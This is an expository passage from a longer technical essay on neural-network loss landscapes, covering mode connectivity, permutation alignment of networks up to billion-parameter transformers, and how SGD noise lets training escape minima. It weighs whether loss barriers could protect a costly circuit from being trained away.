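A path of constant accuracy would be much weaker evidence than a path of low loss. In a ReLU network with $n$ layers and no normalisation, multiplying all the weights by $t$ and the biases in layer $i$ by $t^i$ multiplies every output by $t^n$, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same for any $t > 0$. As Garipov and colleagues point out, any two such networks can therefore be joined by shrinking one to zero and then growing the other, without losing accuracy anywhere except at the origin. The training loss rises a great deal along the way, because smaller outputs give the correct answers lower probability.

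The low-loss curves pass through networks that compute different functions. Combining the predictions of 50 networks along one curve gave a test error of 21.03% on CIFAR-100, against 22.0% for the two endpoints combined, so the networks in between must make partly different mistakes.

#### Later work

Low-loss paths are also far from unique. Garipov and colleagues trained two bent paths between the same pair of VGG-16 networks and found that the bends were 29.6 units apart, while the networks were 50 apart. They cite follow-up work by Gotmare and others that joined networks trained with different optimisers, batch sizes, learning rates and weight decay. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) extends the work from curves to many-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many independently trained networks. *Deep Learning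 is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that most of the supposedly strange behaviour of neural networks also occurs in simpler models, but lists mode connectivity among the features that distinguish neural networks.

### One spare unit

Why should there be a low path at all? The two-unit network that returns the size of a number without its sign gives a clue. Its weights $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ compute the same function, yet every path between them reaches a loss of at least 0.5. Now add a third unit with weight zero. The following route swaps the two jobs:

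$$(1,-1,0)\to(0,-1,1)\to(-1,0,1)\to(-1,1,0)$$

The new unit gradually takes over positive inputs from the first unit. The first unit, now idle, takes over negative inputs from the second, and the second then takes over positive inputs from the new one. At each stage the weights of the two units involved add up to the same total, so the network still gets both training examples right and the loss stays at zero. Draxler and colleagues give a similar example in which a spare unit fills in while two others swap roles.

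Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, prove a general version for smooth activations. Suppose a network with one hidden layer of ten units has just enough units to reach zero loss, and can do so in only one way apart from reordering those units. Its zero-loss weight settings are then 3,628,800 isolated points, one for each ordering. Adding an eleventh unit joins them all into a single connected set. Deeper networks need one extra unit in every hidden layer.

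But perfect solutions can be hard to reach even when they are connected. When Şimşek and colleagues trained five-unit networks to copy a four-unit one, only some of 50 random starts succeeded, whereas networks of 45 units succeeded every time. They explain this partly by counting flat points. Each flat point of a narrower network becomes many families of flat points in a wider one, because its units can be duplicated in many ways. If the task needs 100 units and the network has 101, each flat point of a 99-unit network produces about 25 times as many families as the zero-loss set has pieces. In very wide networks, the zero-loss pieces far outnumber these families. The counts don't measure how often training reaches either kind of point, so they support the explanation without proving it.

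The bigger limitation for this question is that the connectivity theorem covers only networks with zero loss, and no circuit in such a network is globally costly. To apply to protected circuits, a theorem must also cover networks with higher loss.

### When all the low ground joins up

In the picture of water rising over the landscape, the flooded area at level $c$ is the set of all weight settings with a loss of at most $c$, called a sublevel set. It may be one connected lake or several separate ones. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) defines a spurious valley as a lake that contains no global minimum. If there are no spurious valleys, every weight setting has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never increases.

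For a costly circuit, the ideal result is that, for every loss level, the networks at or below that level form a single connected set. At the costly network's own level, this set contains that network and every better one, including those without the circuit, so the best-path barrier is exactly zero. The absence of spurious valleys is slightly weaker, because there may be several separate sets, each with a global minimum, and the minimum that the costly network can reach might still contain the circuit.

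Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved both properties for sufficiently wide networks. Let $N$ be the number of training examples. If one hidden layer has at least $N$ units, there are no spurious valleys, and if the first hidden layer has at least $2N$, there is only one lake. Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, lowered the second requirement to $N+1$. With one hidden layer of only $N$ units, the global minima can fall into separate pieces for some datasets. The theorems hold for any convex penalty, including squared error and cross-entropy, but require the later layers to get steadily narrower and the units to be similar to leaky ReLUs. For ordinary ReLUs, Nguyen's 2019 results require every hidden layer to have at least $N$ units for the weaker property and $2N$ for the stronger.

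#### Why $N+1$ units are enough

With one hidden layer, the argument again shifts contributions between units. On $N$ training examples, each hidden unit produces a list of $N$ numbers. Among any $N+1$ such lists, at least one is a weighted sum of the others. The units that produce those other lists can take over the redundant unit's contribution by changing their outgoing weights, which leaves every output on the training data unchanged. The redundant unit then no longer affects the output, so its incoming weights can move to any values without changing the loss, including those of a unit in the better network.

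Repeating this replaces the whole hidden layer without changing the loss. The two networks then differ only in their outgoing weights. The loss is convex in those weights, so moving them in a straight line to their values in the better network never raises the loss above its starting value. This path removes any circuit the old hidden layer contained, however thoroughly the other units had adapted to it.

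#### Widths in practice

No barrier can protect a costly circuit in a network that meets these conditions, but hardly any network in use comes close to meeting them. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while Draxler and colleagues describe the layers of modern image classifiers as having dozens or hundreds of units or channels. A language model's training examples are individual next-word predictions, which number in the trillions, while even the largest layers have only tens of thousands of units. Transformers also lack the fully connected, narrowing structure that the theorems assume. Nguyen leaves open whether greater depth could have the same effect at widths well below $N$.

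A guarantee of this kind is impossible for ReLU networks with one hidden layer without a condition that ties width to data. Venturi and colleagues proved that for any number of units and any height, there is a data distribution that gives the loss a spurious valley no path can leave without climbing at least that height. This doesn't contradict the positive theorems, because such data must contain more distinct inputs than the network has units.

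They constructed that data to be as bad as possible. But for more typical data, they proved that a one-hidden-layer network with random hidden weights very probably has a path along which the squared error never rises and ends close to the best possible loss. The remaining gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of hidden units. The path changes only the outgoing weights, because a large random collection of hidden units is varied enough to build a good solution from.

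Training has changed the hidden units of a network with a costly circuit, and they may no longer have the variety that the proof needs at its starting point. In the planar teacher-student networks of Zimmermann and colleagues, for example, the units at any flat point with positive output weights share a limited number of directions, however many units there are. The proof suggests that a random start is less likely to lie in a bad valley, but training can still move the network from there into one.

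### Flat minima without a valley

Training can stop at a bad local minimum even where a theorem rules out spurious valleys. The path that the theorem guarantees may be flat for a long way before the loss falls, and gradient descent has no slope to follow there. Both Nguyen and Zimmermann et al. note that width conditions based on the number of examples do not exclude flat spurious minima.

ReLU networks can have spurious local minima however wide they are. If a small network is at a spurious local minimum on a finite training set, we can widen it by adding any number of units with offsets so negative that they output zero on every training example. The added units still output zero after a small change to their parameters, and a small change to the original units can't lower the loss because they are already at a minimum. The wider network is therefore also at a local minimum, and the gradient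 on every added unit is zero.

Yet if there are enough silent units to hold a better solution, the network can reach it along a path where the loss never rises, as it can with the idle units in the argument about blending two algorithms. A costly circuit among the original units would then have no barrier around it, but gradient descent would still leave it in place.

Nguyen describes another way training can fail even when all the low-loss regions are connected. From a bad starting point, the loss can keep falling towards a value that isn't the lowest possible, while the weights grow without limit and never reach a minimum. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) likewise say in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* that connectivity suggests a local search is unlikely to get completely stuck, but doesn't imply that it will find the global minimum efficiently.

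### Networks that can lose half their units

The theorems about wide layers don't explain the experiments, whose networks are far too narrow. Kuditipudi and colleagues looked for an explanation in a property that trained networks of realistic size might have. They call a network $\epsilon$-dropout stable if there is at least one way to remove half of the units in each hidden layer and rescale the rest that raises the loss by no more than $\epsilon$. Removing a random half may raise it more. (Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each step.)

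Their theorem says that if networks $A$ and $B$ are both $\epsilon$-dropout stable, some path between them satisfies

$$L(\phi(t))\le\max\{L(A),L(B)\}+\epsilon$$

With one hidden layer, the path first shifts the outgoing weights of $A$ until only its good half contributes to the output. The loss is convex in those weights, so it rises by at most $\epsilon$. The other half's incoming weights no longer affect the output, so they can be changed to those of the good half of $B$. Next, the path shifts the outgoing weights from the half that came from $A$ to the half that came from $B$. The remaining units of $A$ can then become the rest of $B$. In a deeper network, the path repeats these steps layer by layer, and the number of straight segments grows in proportion to the depth.

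The two networks need not have the same loss, so the theorem applies directly to a costly circuit. If $A$ contains the circuit and $B$ is a better network without it, the loss along the path rises at most $\epsilon$ above $A$'s. With Gao's values, $A$ has a loss of 0.1 and $B$ a loss of 0. If the better half of $A$ alone has a loss of 0.12, and the better half of $B$ has a lower loss than that, the loss along the path rises at most 0.02 above $A$'s.

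The circuit may be in the half of $A$ that remains. The condition is therefore that the network has room to build a replacement alongside the circuit, not that it can do without the circuit. The proved barriers in small networks are consistent with this. In the six-unit student with one reversed unit, every other unit copies a different unit of the teacher, so no three units could replace all six.

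The extra loss along these paths should shrink as networks get wider. Kuditipudi and colleagues show that networks whose outputs change little under internal noise are also dropout stable, with an $\epsilon$ that shrinks like one over the square root of the width if the other measures of stability stay the same. A path of only ten straight segments can connect two such networks, whatever their depth. Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, derive dropout stability from stochastic gradient descent instead of assuming it. They find that the extra loss on the path is of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ for layers of $n$ units. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 units reduces that expression from 0.083 to 0.011, though the extra loss depends as much on the constant in front of the expression as on the rate.

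These results don't cover every minimum. Kuditipudi and colleagues construct a two-layer network with more units than it needs in which some of the best solutions have no low-loss path between them. They conclude that an explanation of the experiments has to rely on properties of the solutions that training finds. A minimum that protects a circuit might be one of the exceptions, but one can test a particular network by removing half its units in the way that raises the loss least. That rise is an upper limit on the barrier, provided that there is a better network that passes the same test. If the circuit raises the loss only slightly, the limit has to be very tight to be useful, because a barrier of 0.001 blocks gradient descent with very small steps as completely as a barrier of 1.

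### From ordinary pairs to a costly circuit

Experiments with curved paths show that real networks with a high straight-line barrier between them often have an almost level path around it. They rule out the once-common picture that each training run ends in its own pit with high walls on all sides. It is harder to draw conclusions about costly circuits from these results.

A cross-entropy loss cannot be negative, so in the DenseNet-100 networks, which have a training loss of 0.0005 on CIFAR-10, no circuit can have a gap $G$ of more than 0.0005. The flattest paths come from networks like these, where removing a circuit could barely lower the loss. The small convolutional networks have a high remaining loss, and Draxler and colleagues found rises of 0.1 to 0.3 on the paths between them. Language models also have a high remaining loss, because no model can predict the next word of a text perfectly.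 The closest case here is the recurrent network of Garipov and colleagues, with a rise of 0.06 on test data, but it is tiny by current standards.

The experiment could also miss a barrier because of its choice of endpoints. Both endpoints come from the same kind of training and have nearly the same loss, whereas a network with a protected circuit would have a higher loss than one with the alternative. If only one run in a thousand ends with such a circuit, a sample of ten networks will probably not include it. If every run ends with it, for instance because it is useful early in training, both endpoints contain it, and a level path between them may keep it throughout without crossing the barrier.

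A low-loss path refutes the adaptation premise however it was found, even if the search fixed the destination in advance and so used information that gradient descent doesn't use. That difference does matter for the further conclusion that training would remove the circuit, since gradient descent has no slope to follow along a level path. A fixed destination isn't always necessary, because Benton and colleagues can start from a single trained network and find a low-loss region within a few passes through the data. But they were looking for more networks of similar quality, and gradient descent would have to find a better one.

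A direct test would look for a path from a network with a known costly circuit to a better network without it, and measure how much the loss rises above its starting value along the way. If the search found a low-loss path, the circuit's survival would need another explanation, such as a flat loss or slow training. Experiments that connect image classifiers relying on different visual cues are closer to this test than experiments that connect networks differing only in their random starting weights.

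## Straight-line barriers and the alignment of matching units

A curved path around a loss barrier shows that the barrier can be avoided, but not when it formed or whether the two networks it separates are different solutions or copies of the same one. Experiments on straight lines have made more progress on both questions. All the barriers in this section are measured along straight lines, mostly between networks with similar losses, so the choice of formula for barrier height makes little difference.

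### Splitting a training run in two

Frankle and colleagues trained an image classifier for $k$ steps and made two copies of it. They finished training both copies on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random distortions. Then they measured the error rate along the straight line between the two finished networks. They varied $k$ to find out how much training two runs must share to end up with no barrier between them.

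With $k=0$, the copies start from identical weights and differ only in the randomness of training. Even so, only LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, had no barrier. For every larger network, the error along the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Copies that split later had no such barrier.

| Network | Images | Shared training after which there is no barrier |
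|---|---|---|
| LeNet | handwritten digits | none |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. The figures for the two networks trained on it are for test error. On the training images, ResNet-50 needed a longer period of shared training, and Inception-v3 still had a barrier at every split point that Frankle and colleagues tried.

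Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could have produced this result. To check, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, giving every copy a full-length training run after the split. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

A run therefore seems to settle early into one region of weight space, and later randomness only affects where in that region it ends. This bears on the arrival premise, because if a ridge separates networks with a costly circuit from better ones without it, the early part of training may largely determine which side a run ends on. But if a circuit forms after the split in only one copy, and the loss never rises on the line between the two copies, no ridge protects it.

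However, Gao's dangerous network goes wrong on only 1% of inputs, so a barrier that doubled its error rate would add one percentage point, which is below the 2% threshold that Frankle and colleagues use.

#### The ridge during training

Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 and measured the loss along the line between the copies throughout training. Copies that split at the start had a wide ridge between them from then on. Those that split after one or two passes through the data first moved downhill together, but a lower ridge formed between them within 10 to 20 further passes and remained as the final barrier. Copies that split after 15 passes had only a small bump between them.

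They also estimate the barrier from the two finished networks alone. Let $d$ be the difference between their weights, $H_1$ and $H_2$ the curvature of the loss at each, and $\alpha$ the fraction of the way from the first to the second. Extending the curvature at each end along the line, and giving more weight to the nearer end, leads to

$$B(\alpha)\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\;d^\top\big[\alpha H_1+(1-\alpha)H_2\big]\,d$$

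If the curvature stays the same, the formula gives four times the barrier for networks twice as far apart. Singh and colleagues found that these estimates came reasonably close to the barriers they measured. But the formula doesn't include the loss in the middle of the line. In their toy example, the loss is $(\theta^2-1)^2$, with minima at $-1$ and $1$ and a true barrier of 1. The curvature at both minima is 8 and the distance is 2, so the formula gives 4.

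### Why the order of the units creates barriers

Reordering hidden units can put a loss barrier between two copies of the same network, as it did for the absolute-value network. Nothing makes training runs that start from different random weights order their hidden units the same way. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about $10^{3498}$ equivalent orderings, so two runs will practically never end up with the same one by chance.

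Entezari and colleagues conjectured that in wide networks, differences in the order of hidden units account for essentially all of the barrier between ordinary training runs. In their formal version, a network above some width trained by stochastic gradient descent very probably belongs to a set $S$. For any two networks in $S$, the hidden units of one can be reordered so that the barrier on the straight line between them is about zero. If a network with a costly circuit and a better one without it both belonged to $S$, the adaptation premise would fail, or very nearly fail, for that pair.

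But the conjecture allows exceptions, and a run that ends with a protected circuit might be one. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) constructed solutions that no reordering of units can connect by a straight line of low loss. These solutions don't come from ordinary training, so they don't contradict the conjecture, but their existence means it can't follow from the architecture alone.

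Entezari and colleagues proved the conjecture only for wide networks with one hidden layer at their random starting weights. They tested it indirectly in trained networks, because there are too many orderings of the units to try them all. If the conjecture is right, the barriers between networks from different runs should be similar to those between shuffled copies of a single network. They compared the two cases across more than 3,000 trained networks and found similar barriers. This is weaker evidence for deep networks, because their barriers had levelled off at a high value that two very different kinds of pair could both reach.

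The conjecture is also stronger than what most experiments test. Experiments usually find a new ordering for each pair of networks, whereas under the informal version of the conjecture, each network has one ordering that works with every other network. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports evidence for an intermediate claim, that a single reordering connects two training runs at every matching stage. The weaker pairwise claim would be enough to rule out a barrier protecting a costly circuit, because a barrier-free path to one better network is enough.

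### Matching units by their weights

Ainsworth and colleagues turned the idea into a practical method called weight matching. Units with similar incoming and outgoing weights probably do similar jobs, so the method searches for the ordering of one network's units that brings its weights as close as possible to the other's.

Networks A and B both have the two-unit design used earlier, with all outgoing weights equal to 1. Network A has incoming weights $1$ and $-1$. Network B comes from another run and has incoming weights $-0.9$ and $1.1$, so its units compute the same two functions as A's in the opposite order, with small errors.

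1. Score every possible pairing. Multiply the incoming weight of A's unit by that of B's unit, do the same with the outgoing weights, and add the results.

| | B's unit 1 | B's unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's unit 1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| A's unit 2 | 1.9 | −0.1 |

2. Choose the one-to-one assignment with the highest total. Keeping B's order gives $0.1-0.1=0$, and swapping its units gives $2.1+1.9=4$.
3. Swap B's units, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights together, so that B still computes the same function.
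4. Measure the loss on the straight line from A to the reordered B.

Without the swap, the network halfway between A and B has incoming weights of $0.05$ and $0.05$ and a loss of 0.905. With the swap, its incoming weights are $1.05$ and $-0.95$ and its loss is 0.0025. B's loss is 0.01 and A's is zero, and the loss falls steadily along the new line from B to A.

With several hidden layers, the scores for one layer depend on the order of the units in the layers on either side, because each weight joins two layers. Weight matching therefore goes through the layers in random order, finds the best assignment for each while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that it always stops. But it may not find the best overall ordering, because with two or more hidden layers the full problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently.

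The method doesn't use the training data and takes seconds to a few minutes. It completely removed the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits, and matching reduced the barrier on ImageNet by 67%. A far slower method, which searches for the ordering of units that gives the halfway network the lowest loss, did only slightly better. None of this worked on networks from early in training, so the low barriers after matching result from training.

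### What width changes

Ainsworth and colleagues reached a zero barrier between ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 only by making them much wider. According to Ito and colleagues, ResNet-20 needs 32 times its standard width and VGG-16 needs 4 times. Widening ResNet-20 that much increases its weights from 274,000 to roughly 280 million, for a training set of 50,000 images.

Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 networks at several widths and report that loss barriers stay large after weight matching at the standard width and at twice that width. Ainsworth and colleagues offer two possible explanations for barriers between narrow networks. The method may miss a suitable ordering of the units, or the networks may differ in ways that no reordering can undo.

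A little extra width can raise the barrier. Entezari and colleagues found that the barrier before matching grew with width until the network was about large enough to fit its training data, then shrank. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, find a related pattern after matching in two-layer student networks that copy a teacher network. The barrier falls, rises and falls again as the student gets wider. Depth has a clearer effect. On handwritten digits, Entezari and colleagues measured a barrier of 0.017 for a network with one wide hidden layer and 0.885 for ResNet-18, although ResNet-18 made fewer mistakes on test images.

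#### Wide networks without matching

Ito and colleagues averaged wide networks without reordering their units, although most researchers assumed that width helps because it offers more orderings to choose from. After correcting the confidence of the predictions, they measured the barrier in test loss at the midpoint. It was 0.066 for VGG-11 at 16 times its standard width and 0.087 for ResNet-20 at 32 times. With weight matching, the barriers were higher, at 0.177 and 0.173. These higher barriers seem to conflict with the zero barrier that Ainsworth and colleagues found, but the networks differed. Kiss and colleagues point out that the earlier result was limited to networks with one kind of normalisation, the step that keeps signals at a standard scale.

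Ito and colleagues explain the result by what the layers do. In these wide networks, most units in a layer stay close to zero, and the two networks use largely different ones. Each network's weights also barely respond to the other's signals. Averaging the weights therefore puts two weakened networks side by side in the same layers. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the weights comes from network $a$, the output of layer $\ell$ is approximately

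$$f_\ell\approx\lambda^\ell f_\ell^{(a)}+(1-\lambda)^\ell f_\ell^{(b)}$$

The powers arise because each layer weakens the signal again. This also makes the averaged network underconfident, so it needs the correction. Ito and colleagues tested the formula at the midpoint. If it also holds elsewhere, the output switches abruptly from one network to the other as $\lambda$ changes. In a ten-layer network with $\lambda=0.6$, network $a$ would contribute about 58 times as much to the output as network $b$.

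This is nearly the blend of two complete algorithms discussed earlier. In that blend, the loss can't rise above that of the worse algorithm, however strongly the parts of each algorithm depend on one another. A network wide enough to behave like this would have a path along which a costly circuit fades out while a better network takes over.

This depends heavily on how the networks were trained. Ito and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.003, and large barriers returned when it was lowered to 0.0001. Weak decay lets each network use more of its units, so the two networks interfere with each other.

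### Transformers

Aligning transformers takes more than reordering their units. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider set of changes that leave a transformer's function intact.

- **Reordering.** Units in a feed-forward layer can trade places, as in other networks.
- **Reordering and splitting.** Attention heads can trade places too, because the layer adds up their outputs. One head can also become two weaker copies that add up to the original.
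- **Rotation.** Every layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. The normalisation step divides this list by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change, so the weights that read from the stream can undo a rotation that the weights writing to it have introduced.
- **Invertible maps.** Inside a head, the query and key weights, which decide where the head looks, matter only through their product. Any invertible change to one can therefore be cancelled in the other.

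A head with one query weight and one key weight shows why the last kind matters. The pairs $(4,1)$ and $(1,4)$ both have a product of 4, so the head behaves the same with either. The midpoint between them, $(2.5,2.5)$, has a product of 6.25, and reordering heads or units would not fix this mismatch.

Theus and colleagues start from weight matching and improve the alignment by gradient descent. At each step, they blend the two networks in a random proportion near one half, measure the blend's loss, and adjust the aligning transformation to lower that loss. Each original network computes the same function throughout. They tested this on small vision transformers and a six-layer GPT-2-style language model.

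| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, only reordering in the residual stream | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.41 |

#### Models with billions of weights

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied the approach to published models. They also learned the changes inside attention heads and transformed both networks instead of fitting one to the other. For language models, they measured loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

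| Pair of models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |
| ViT-Large (images) | 6.47 | 0.66 |

In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a version with duplicates removed. Most of the barrier between them came from the way each model happened to arrange its computation. Size doesn't seem to prevent alignment either, since the largest Pythia pair aligns as well as the 160-million-weight pair.

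OLMo-7B is about as large as Pythia-6.9B but still has a barrier of 1.53. Its perplexity rises from about 11 at the ends of the line to 52 in the middle. Li and Shen suspect that differences in data, starting weights or optimisation are the cause. The length of the search can't be the whole explanation, because they gave both models the same 20,000 steps.

Even the low barriers correspond to noticeably worse performance. A rise of 0.18 in loss increases perplexity by about 20%, and ViT-Large's accuracy drops from 83% and 86% at the two ends of the line to 69% at the worst point. Performance on other tasks suffers more. A matched blend of the two Pythia-1B models answered 64% of the questions in a science test correctly, compared with 84% for an original model. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell from 71% to 56%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

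Another possible problem is that the loss is lower a short way in from each end of the line than at the end itself. For Pythia-6.9B, perplexity starts at 13.2, falls to 9.7 a tenth of the way along, rises to 15.7 in the middle, and falls to 9.8 before ending at 13.0. Kiss and colleagues found a similar improvement near the ends for aligned image classifiers, but it was only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy at 16 times the standard width.

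Much of the large dip in Pythia probably comes from the search, because Li and Shen tuned the transformations on WikiText. The tuning leaves the functions of the two end models unchanged, but it can adapt every blend between them to that kind of text. The loss rises by 0.48 from the bottom of the dip to the peak, far more than 0.18. Gradient descent on the Pile would face the barrier in Pile loss, which may well be higher than the barrier in WikiText loss.

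#### Mixtures of experts

Some large models have layers made up of many subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes for a given input. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove that only two changes leave such a layer's function intact, apart from special cases and changes inside the experts. These are reordering the experts along with their gate scores and adding the same amount to every score. After matching the experts, they found low barriers in several variants of the design.

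### Reading a low or a high barrier

If the barrier after alignment is close to zero, no ridge separates the first network from a copy of the second. This also holds when both networks have been transformed. Li and Shen prove that one can undo the first network's transformation along the whole line without changing the loss anywhere, so that the line starts at the original network and ends at a different copy of the second. For Pythia, they first rewrite the normalisation in a simpler form, so the line runs through the weights of the rewritten model, not exactly through the space in which Pythia was trained.

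A barrier that remains after alignment is much harder to interpret, because part of it may exist only because the search missed a better alignment. The same proof shows that any straight line available by transforming both networks is also available by transforming just one. Yet transforming both reduced the barrier for Pythia-160M from 0.27 to 0.18. At least a third of the earlier figure was therefore due to imperfect alignment, and a better search might lower the new figure as well. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width because there are so many orderings to check.

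The networks may also do the task in different ways, so that some units in one have no counterpart in the other. In the Hugging Face pair, one network learned from the Pile and the other from educational web pages, and the pair's barrier of 0.55 is well above the 0.19 for Pythia-1.4B. Different mechanisms are a plausible reason, although the architectures differ too. Even if the mechanisms do differ, a curved path may avoid the region of high loss, as it does in the two-weight example.

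But sometimes the ridge is real. The six-unit student with one reversed unit has such a ridge, even though each of its units has an obvious partner in the teacher. Measuring the loss only along the straight line would not distinguish this case from a poor alignment or from two different mechanisms.

None of these experiments used a pair of networks in which one was known to contain a costly circuit that the other lacked. The losses of the two Pythia-6.9B models on WikiText differ by only about 0.02, so it is unlikely that only one of them contains such a circuit, unless other differences between the models offset its effect on the loss.

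Ainsworth and colleagues came closest to using networks with a known difference. They trained one classifier mostly on the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and another mostly on the last 50. After matching, a blend of the two had a lower test loss on all the classes than either original, though not a higher accuracy. Each network had something useful that the other lacked, so combining them could lower the loss without removing anything harmful from either.

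## Whether training climbs over barriers

The premise that training can't climb over a loss barrier holds for gradient descent that follows the exact slope in very small steps. Real training takes larger, noisy steps, so it sometimes increases the loss.

### Escape by noise

Every small batch gives a slightly wrong slope. Most of these errors cancel, but occasionally a run of them pushes the weights in the same direction and carries them over a pass. The average wait grows exponentially with the height of the climb, as it does for the atoms in a block of metal. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, prove this relation for stochastic gradient descent. If the noise in the slope has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the number of steps grows roughly as

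$$\tau\sim\exp\left(\frac{2\,\Delta L}{\eta\,\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\Delta L$ is the climb from the minimum to the pass and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A further factor, which depends on the curvature at the minimum and at the pass, matters much less.

In the one-weight curve with Gao's two minima, the climb out of the worse minimum is 0.051. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the exponent is 10.2 and the exponential is about 28,000. Halving the learning rate doubles the exponent, which squares the exponential to about 780 million. Doubling the batch size has the same effect because it halves the variance. A climb of 0.001 gives a factor of only 1.2, so it barely slows the escape at this noise level. Returning from the better minimum requires a climb of 0.151, so it takes about 500 million times longer than the escape. Noise of this simple kind therefore favours the lower minimum in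 the long run.

Azizian and colleagues checked the relation on a function of two variables with three minima, using 500 runs at each step size. The logarithm of the average time to reach the best minimum rose linearly with $1/\eta$, at close to the predicted slope. Some runs started in one trap and fell into a deeper one on the way, and these dominated the average. The average time therefore depends mainly on the worst trap that training may fall into, even if an easier route exists.

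Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the idea on very small linear networks, with 170 weights in three layers and two features to learn. A penalty on the size of the weights creates a local minimum at which the network has learned only one of the features. Networks with random starting weights learned both within about 10 passes through the data. A network placed at that minimum stayed there for about 5,500 passes and then left abruptly. When Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate, the logarithm of the escape time was almost exactly linear in batch size divided by learning rate.

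They estimate an effective barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the climb of 0.003 on the lowest path out. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the noise can push the weights. The straight line in their plot is firmer evidence than the factor of 50, because converting its slope into a barrier height requires fixing the constant that relates noise strength to learning rate and batch size. If the factor is roughly right, a network can stay behind a low pass for much longer than the pass's height suggests, because noise rarely pushes the weights through it.

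This trap stops a network from gaining a useful feature, not from losing a harmful one. Only networks that start in the trap get stuck there, so the experiment supports the claim that noise can help networks escape but doesn't show that ordinary training leads into such traps.

### How minibatch noise differs

The simple formula assumes noise of constant strength in every direction, and minibatch noise isn't like that. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, show that near a minimum with squared-error loss its covariance is approximately

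$$\Sigma(\theta)\approx\frac{2L(\theta)}{B}\,H$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $H$ is the matrix of curvatures at the minimum. The noise is stronger where the loss is higher, and stronger in steep directions than in flat ones. The escape rate then depends on the ratio of the two losses, not on their difference:

$$\text{rate}\propto\left(\frac{L_{\text{pass}}}{L_{\text{min}}}\right)^{-\left(\frac{B}{\eta h}+1-\frac n2\right)}$$

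Here $h$ is the curvature at the minimum along the escape path, and $n$ is the number of directions with appreciable curvature. Suppose the whole exponent is $-10$. Climbing from a loss of 0.1 to 0.151, as in Gao's example, slows the escape by a factor of about 60. The same climb of 0.051 from a minimum with a loss of 0.01 slows it by a factor of about 70 million. If the formula carried over to a language model with a loss of 2, the factor would be 1.3.

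That would make a protected circuit in a language model easier to train away, since the high remaining loss keeps the noise strong. Mori and colleagues found signs that noise also grows with the loss under cross-entropy. But language models train on very large batches, which could make the exponent far larger than 10, so the last figure is only an illustration.

The noise's dependence on direction can also make escape harder. Noise vanishes along flat directions, and Mori and colleagues describe the weights as frozen there. Noise therefore does little to move a circuit out of a minimum when the exit lies at the far end of a flat floor. The theorem of Azizian and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it requires some noise in every direction.

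Two other departures make escape easier. Gradient noise may have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), escapes then come mostly from single large jumps rather than a slow accumulation of small pushes. *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in non-stationary regime* (2021) finds that the alignment of noise with curvature divides the exponent by the square root of the largest curvature. A hundredfold increase in that curvature would therefore make the exponent ten times smaller.

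*The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) reports much faster departures. Its experiments train networks almost to convergence on the full dataset, then switch to small batches at the same learning rate. From sharp minima, every network tested reached a region of high loss within 10 steps. In the paper's theory, the time this takes depends only on the logarithm of the barrier's height. However, a network that reaches high loss has not necessarily crossed the barrier, since it could come back down on the side it left.

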